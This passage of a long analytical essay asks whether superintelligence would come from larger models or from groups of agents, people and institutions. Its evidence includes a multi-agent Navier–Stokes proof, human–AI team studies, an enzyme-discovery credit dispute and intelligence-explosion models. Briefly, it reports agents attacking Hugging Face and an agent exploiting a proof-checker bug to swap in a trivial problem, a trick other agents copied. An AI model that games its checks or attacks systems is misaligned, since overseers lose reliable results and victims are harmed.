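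People contributed more than the choice of problem. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They had already released proofs of related results, checked with Lean. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. The introduction to Naam's post links to a VentureBeat report that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private Codex data. This doesn't establish that the model used the drafts. If the model did use them, part of the credit would belong to two mathematicians who were not in the group.

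The result is not yet an accepted solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication and then at least two years for other mathematicians to examine and accept the proof, so it can't award the prize before September 2028.

Even if the proof is correct, the number of agents does not show what made it possible. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working without a break. Perhaps a single copy of the model could have found the proof in that century, in which case the model already had the ability and the group only made it faster. Perhaps each attempt had a small chance of success and OpenAI made many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, 10,000 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. Or perhaps the agents needed one another's partial results,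 and the proof depended on how they shared them.

A few more runs would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI could give the same problem to 10,000 agents that can't communicate, to 100 agents for a hundred times as long, and to 10,000 copies of an older model. If the agents that can't communicate also succeeded, the model and the compute would explain the result. If only the communicating agents succeeded, organisation would explain a large part of it. The models must not have been trained on the finished proof, and one success or failure would not be enough to estimate the odds. This would be easier with many moderately difficult problems than with one very famous problem.

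### Speed or harder solutions?

Naam thinks that in such comparisons, a group's advantage over one agent would mostly be speed, and that adding agents does much less to help a group solve harder problems. Ten thousand agents can answer ten thousand unrelated emails in about the time one agent takes to answer one. But if every agent gets stuck at the same point in a proof, the group may get stuck there too.

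He sets out a ladder of possible returns. At the top, twice as many agents produce more than twice the output. On the next rung output doubles with the number of agents. Below that come power laws, in which output grows as the number of agents *n* raised to some exponent *a* below 1:

$$\text{output}=n^{a},\qquad \text{so doubling it takes } 2^{1/a} \text{ times as many agents}$$

| Exponent *a* | Increase in agents needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents compared with one |
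|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2.5 times |

If output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.1, a million agents would produce about four times as much as one, and a billion about eight times. Logarithmic returns are weaker, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount. In the weakest case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams on harder problems fits these last two cases, far below what forecasts of automated AI research usually assume.

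The controlled studies mostly fit his account. The flag game has a best group size, and in the regression by Kim and colleagues the number of agents had no clear effect of its own. But those groups were small. Naam admits there is less data than he would like, and some of his curves extrapolate from experiments with modest numbers of agents to a billion, a range no one has tested.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure output. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near the top even if the group could solve much harder problems. On long enough problems, speed is hard to distinguish from ability. A proof that would take one agent a century is out of reach in practice, so a group that finds it in four days can do something the single agent can't. His argument is strongest for problems that depend on a single new idea, like the last step to general relativity, because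 dividing the work doesn't help with them.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the post, finds the argument persuasive but is unsure how much it matters while the models themselves keep improving. For someone who accepts the single-model claim, weak returns from adding agents would not be an obstacle to superintelligence.

### Agents trained to cooperate

The exponent may not be fixed. A well-run company gets more out of a thousand employees than a badly run one does, and Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests treating the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that can itself improve. If it improves, curves based on today's groups will underestimate what future groups can achieve.

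Developers could improve groups of agents through training. Many of the groups that researchers have tested used models trained to work alone, and a programmer then gave each agent a role. In 2025 Epoch AI expected these fixed roles to disappear as developers trained models to decide how many helpers to start and how to divide a task. It also expected that most economically important tasks could be divided this way, but acknowledged that nobody knew the true share.

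OpenAI has since begun this kind of training. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* cites Noam Brown, who works on it there. He says the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. In June 2025 Brown had compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen because they were isolated and had no civilisation. He now says cooperation was very difficult to train. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 divided themselves into teams without being told to, which suggests that the training had a large effect.

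The management scholar Ethan Mollick once expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise AI agents, much as they do when they build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he writes that he now thinks AI can learn to organise work too, and he considers his mistake an example of Sutton's bitter lesson.

If he is right, more training compute would give agents the ability to organise, as the scaling view predicts. The ability to solve the hardest problems could still belong to the group and disappear when its members can't communicate, as the social view predicts. But if agents learn to cooperate by trial and error, that would weaken the social view's expectation that developers will need a century of research on human teams to arrange their agents well.

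The voting example shows a drawback of training agents together. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Agents that have learned to trust one another's messages may coordinate better but also repeat one another's mistakes more often. Where no program can catch those mistakes, a group may do better if some members come from different developers or answer before seeing the discussion.

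## Are people and institutions still needed once models are strong?

One reason to keep people involved is that they are likely to make different mistakes from AI agents, so they might add ability that the agents lack. Another is that institutions, such as companies, hospitals and regulators, may be needed to turn ability into results. Either could be true without the other. For example, an AI system might design a drug with no human help and still need a hospital to test it. Whether people add ability concerns what produces it and where it is located, while the need for institutions concerns what limits its effects.

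### Does a human partner improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The AI has augmented the person if the pair does better than the person alone. There is synergy if the pair does better than either alone, which is the standard for collective intelligence applied to a group of two.

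On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the stronger partner, whether the person or the AI, did better still working alone. Human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the stronger partner alone, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone, but better than only 41% of the results from the stronger partner.

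The results differed by type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that figure comes from only 34 results and could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each answered the whole question, and the person then made the final choice.

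It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Pairs gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. One team of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

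If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The pairs judging birds came close to that limit, but the pairs judging reviews often picked the wrong answer when one member had the right one. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

A short calculation shows why this gets harder as models improve. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

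$$P=\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}$$

When a person who is right 81% of the time disagrees with an AI, the person is right in 61% of cases if the AI's accuracy is 73%, 32% if it is 90%, and 4% if it is 99%. At 99%, overruling the AI is almost always a mistake, so to be of any use the person would have to recognise the one disagreement in 25 where the AI is wrong. That is possible if the person knows something the AI doesn't, as a doctor might after examining the patient.

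Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, which includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that human partners are becoming less useful.

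Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. This newer finding is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed. Because peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's.

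A more basic limit of both analyses is that an experiment can only test for synergy if the person and the AI can each attempt the task alone. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this leaves out tasks that neither could do without the other, which are largely what the mixed-system claim is about. The experiments are good evidence against the common assumption that a person who checks a strong model's answers will improve them, but they provide much less evidence about a ten-year research programme.

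### What happened in chess

Chess has a longer record than any of these experiments. In 1998, a year after he lost to a computer, Garry Kasparov played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a chess program during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, he recalled in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*. With computers, they drew 3–3 because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

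In a 2005 online chess tournament, people and computers could enter in any combination. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that how well the players worked with the machines had mattered more than the strength of the players or the hardware. Programs of that period calculated very well but often misjudged long-term plans, so a person who could tell which lines to search more deeply made the team stronger.

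Later programs, such as AlphaZero, lost most of that weakness, and a person who overrules a top program today is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about each move, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. The draws may slightly understate what people still contribute, because perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway, and a player's good idea can't improve on that result.

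The human contribution shrank quickly in chess because programs could improve through self-play, with a clear result after every game. Mathematics and programming also allow quick checks. People's judgement may stay useful for longer in biology, where experiments can take weeks and give ambiguous results.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell what people contributed to a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had made the discovery "autonomously", with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

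Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had copies of Claude search 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as they describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated stretches of DNA beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Nobody yet knows what this system of genes and repeats does, and other scientists have not reviewed the result.

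Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The science journalist Carl Zimmer tells the story in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included them. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years to write code and draft papers, and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. The group had also analysed data from a 2022 experiment and told Claude about the results. Anthropic's agents later retrieved the same data.

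Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says he can't be sure that Claude drew on his work. A model could also have learned about the enzymes, though not necessarily about the repeats, without any private data, since patent applications normally become public after 18 months. In the similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, Zimmer reports that OpenAI has denied training its models on Buckmaster's conversations.

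How much people contributed depends on where one draws the boundary of the system:

- If the system is one agent, it did the noticing itself. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences.
- If it is all 950 agents, the group's main contribution was coverage. The search took about 20,000 hours of agents' time, which would have kept one agent busy for more than two years.
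- If it includes Anthropic's laboratory, people chose the family of enzymes, supplied five examples to start from and carried out every physical experiment.
- If it includes biology as a field, people had also collected the DNA, built the databases and run the 2022 experiment. As Anthropic itself noted, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase.

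Anthropic's announcement uses more than one of these boundaries. It calls the discovery autonomous but also says faster progress in biology will come from agents that collaborate with people at every step.

The boundary doesn't show whether Mestre's work helped. If none of it reached Claude, the agents rediscovered in a day something that a few specialists already knew, which would be impressive evidence of speed but not of going beyond human experts. If his work did reach Claude, part of the ability came from four years of research by Mestre and his colleagues. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts. Searching an enzyme family that nobody has studied would be an even better test, because no unpublished work could leak.

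### From ability to results

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a case for institutions that would hold even if people added nothing to what AI can do. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new model can appear in months, but adoption is limited by how quickly organisations can change.

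Narayanan and Kapoor use the electric motor as a historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. That change also required new skills and new ways of managing, and it took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organisations there have to learn from experience and can't fail thousands of times to find out what works. They think slow adoption also slows the growth of AI's abilities, since some of the knowledge it needs can only come from use in the real world.

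Software is a hard test for this argument, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute a finished product at almost no cost. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compares those who used AI tools with similar developers who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity, measured by the number of commits (saved changes to a program), by 40%. The increase reached 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone.

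Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. In the standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights for illustration, output is

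$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is the AI's work and *H* is the human work, both starting at 1. If the AI's work rises by 180% and the human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by only 26%. But if human tasks such as testing and review also speed up by 180%, output rises by the full 180%.

Review is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before it is added to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that had ordered a doubling of output. If hurried reviewers were letting bad code through, programmers who submitted AI-written changes should have had to fix them later. After an AI-written change, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix within a week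 than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

The requirement for human review can also change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. About 61% have no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but these projects seem to be adapting by reviewing less or by leaving part of the review to agents.

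### Are these only delays?

Someone who expects superintelligence to come from scale can accept all of this and reply that it describes a period of adjustment. The elasticity of 0.25 applies to a process in which people still do certain jobs. If stronger models could do those jobs too, the bottleneck would disappear. New companies might also avoid the slow work of reorganising by using AI for every role from the start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that such firms would have advantages no human company has, because they could copy their best workers and merge what the copies had learned.

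The reply works better for delays inside a company, such as retraining staff or waiting for a reviewer, than for delays that come from outside. A fully automated drug company would still have to wait for patients to respond to a treatment and for a regulator to approve it. Governments could relax the rules, but a more capable model does not change them by itself. The app figures point to another outside limit, since doubling the number of apps doesn't give anyone more hours to use them.

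Slow adoption is also weak evidence about how capable AI is. A laboratory could have a superintelligent system for years before most companies reorganised around it, just as electric motors worked long before factories made good use of them. Some effects also don't depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need any organisation to change how it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger argument about how fast AI will transform the economy than about how capable it will become or how soon it could do harm.

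### Choosing to keep people involved

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. If supervising means catching a model's mistakes, people will get worse at it as models improve. But supervisors also decide what a system should aim for and what it may do, and they don't lose the authority to set its goals when it outperforms them at a task.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), by the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, proposes that developers build AI that is good at doing research with human scientists, including research on how to make AI safer, so that people and machines become more capable together. They think it is a mistake to aim for AI that improves itself without people.

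They give two reasons: this route would be safer, and it would reach superintelligence sooner. The speed claim is a prediction, and the evidence from human–AI teams gives it little support, since pairs have tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two. The safety claim doesn't depend on the speed claim. A developer could reasonably accept slower progress so that people still understand and direct the research, but a competitor might not.

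The poor record of human–AI teams may also reflect what developers have trained models to do. Most training rewards a model for its own answers. A developer who followed Weston and Foerster could instead reward the model for how much better a person does with its help than the person or the model does alone. That would be slow, because every attempt would take some of a person's time, while a program can check thousands of answers in the time it takes someone to read one.

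## Could AI research speed up without the rest of society?

A developer could have AI systems, without people, do the research that produces better AI. If this loop of recursive self-improvement could run inside one company's data centre until it reached superintelligence, the claim that superintelligence must come from people and technology working together would be false. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recounts I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first machine smarter than people. Researchers now disagree about whether his certainty was justified.

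### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive improvement and compare each with a way that human intelligence has grown:

- Genetic improvement changes the design of the system, including its code and its chips.
- Memetic improvement builds up tools, proofs, papers and other data that save effort later. AlphaZero improved this way, without any change to its design.
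- Cooperative improvement comes from dividing the work. Specialised agents waste fewer resources, and the group can spend the savings on more agents and further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned.

Genetic improvement, in which an AI system rewrites its own code, fits the usual picture of a machine that redesigns itself. An AI system can do this quickly, whereas people can't quickly rewrite their genes and in recent history have become more capable mostly through culture and cooperation. Cooperative improvement is the least proven of the three in AI, because today's groups of agents gain mainly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

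One data centre could contain the data, the computing power and a group of AI agents working together. AI research that needed nobody outside the data centre could still depend on how those agents were organised. Its success would show that superintelligence can exist on a single company's machines, but not whether better models or better teamwork had produced it.

### When would progress accelerate?

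A feedback loop does not have to speed up. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, yet Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI research will accelerate only if its workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for improvements becoming harder to find.

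Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this condition in a formula that economists use for innovation in general. The 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. In their model,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\;\propto\;\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software quality, *A*, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software increases research effort, because each copy either needs less compute or can do more. If *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

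Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If λ were 0.5, each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 0.70, and each would take longer than the last even though AI did all the research.

The software behind AI training currently doubles in efficiency about every 4.5 months. Under the formula, nine doublings from there would take about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would by then take about five weeks. But the ninth doubling would last only about two weeks, and training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers would have to train models much faster or find most of the gains by improving existing ones. Under the same formula, software quality would become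 infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The estimates are uncertain. The central values of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three research areas the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in each area. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements in the later stages of training, so the true ratio could be higher.

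A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This value comes from data, though Naam criticises it as an assumption. It is surprisingly high, since researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. For this reason, Whitfill and Wu (2025) don't allow λ to exceed 1 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on large returns from adding researchers, but this does not refute it, because anyone who lowered λ would also have to re-estimate β from the same history.

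### More researchers than a company can use

A company would have plenty of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. This holds only if an expert-level system needs no more compute to run than today's models.

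Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that so many could all be useful at once. A second factory can double output by repeating what the first one does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Useful research effort is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers (*R*) or the technology for dividing up their work and putting the results together (*P*):

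$$R_{\text{useful}}=\min(R,\,P)$$

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, so it would raise *P*.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast *P* improves:

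- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

The values that Chan and colleagues use give a rough idea of the margin. In their model, each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of researchers. If the company could use only some of the new ones, the growth rate would change as follows:

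| Increase in usable researchers with each doubling of *A* | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.31 |
| 80% | 1.13 |
| 65% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 |

Part of the limit comes from steps that have to happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten a single experiment. The rest comes from the difficulty of coordination. Agents that start with the same knowledge and share all their code should be much easier to coordinate than people, so replacing human researchers could raise the limit greatly. But that gain would come only once, and the limit would have to keep rising for research to keep speeding up. Naam's evidence that large groups add little on hard problems suggests that the limit is still low for today's agents.

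The objection applies to forecasts that rely on the number of researchers. Trammell accepts that each researcher could also become more intelligent, and that developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than a human team and so less likely to share the same mistakes.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools let more agents contribute.

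### Chips for experiments

Automated researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas. If ten times as many of them shared the same chips, each could run only a tenth as many experiments. This matters less if they can replace experiments with careful thought. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures how easily they can do so. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping unless the company also runs more experiments.

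Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to research were high enough. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

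The two answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive. More efficient algorithms would not remove this bottleneck, because developers would also use them to build larger frontier models. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then be possible only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

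Their data can't show which assumption is right. They had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they applied its ratio of research to training compute to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much.

Researchers can already learn about large models from small ones, as they do with scaling laws. If an experiment a thousandth of the frontier size were always sufficient, a company could run a thousand times as many, but each would still need more computing power as frontier models grew. To escape this bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to frontier models.

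Tasks that only people can do would create another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research a company could do with unlimited compute:

$$\overline{R}=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here *L* is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks allows at most four times as much research as the same people could do alone. Automating 90% raises the limit to 100 times, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000 times. If people still had to do a small share of the tasks, research could not speed up without limit, but the increase could still be very large. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

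### What AI companies report

Most figures on how much AI companies have automated their research come from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early that year, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

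Writing code and supervised work are easier to count than discoveries. Naam notes that at OpenAI, the number of tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The comparison is rough, because agents also use tokens for other work, and the newer experiments may have been larger or better chosen. Still, we would expect such a gap if agents can prepare many more experiments than the company has chips to run.

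People are also still more involved than one would guess from the coding figures. OpenAI reports that its agents needed human intervention on more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

AI may be catching up with human researchers even in tasks that require judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Another AI system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

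Tests of AI's abilities may not show how much of the real work it has taken over, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Even if researchers knew that share, they couldn't tell whether progress is accelerating without knowing how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if AI can keep speeding it up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

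$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}}\times\; e\;\times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{effect on capability}}>1$$

This calculation assumes that 1% more research effort produces 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. On past trends, 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unknown, *e*, is the percentage by which one more point on the index would increase research effort. Better models could then speed up the research that improves them, but this loop would sustain itself only if *e* were at least 15%.

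Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, which implies a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to make research roughly ten times as productive.

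The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's own estimates. In a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, the reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would amount to only 2–4% per point. The loop would then be about four to seven times too weak, which is fairly close to Naam's estimate of five to ten times, whereas the gap looks much smaller with the 9% figure.

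The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough, although METR's figures would still fall short. The gain per point is probably also rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, and little reassurance about the next few years. It is not fully independent of the other evidence, because Trammell, Whitfill and Wu also worked on it.

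Even a loop that crossed the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other process too.

A forecast that AI research will be fully automated is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because an AI system could build its successor without help and still take as long as people would have taken. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic and also contributed to the paper by Chan and colleagues, gives at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, makes a bolder claim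 in the title of its November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

### Superhuman at what?

A company can test a new training method in its own data centre, but it is much harder to check there whether an AI system has become better at running a business or winning an election. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad abilities, which matter to the economy. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones, so this research could accelerate while most other abilities improved at their usual pace.

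Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI system that improved itself in isolation would probably get higher scores on its developers' tests without becoming equally good at the tasks those tests represent. Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most practice requires contact with the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

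Some evidence of this problem comes from programming, where automatic checking works unusually well. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of agents that had to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. In both cases people could compare the score with what they had wanted, which would be much harder for tasks that nobody in the data centre understood.

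Reed also argues that for many tasks the relevant data does not exist, so a system that could learn from a thousandth as much data would not solve the problem. The internet contains an enormous amount of computer code, which is what programming produces, but for negotiation or management it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Training on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

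Simulations could provide some of the feedback on which attempts work, but a simulated market would need to contain preferences that people reveal only when they make real choices. This is a version of Friedrich Hayek's argument about prices, which the social view also uses. Society would contribute to superintelligence mainly by showing which attempts had worked, even if people could no longer help with the thinking.

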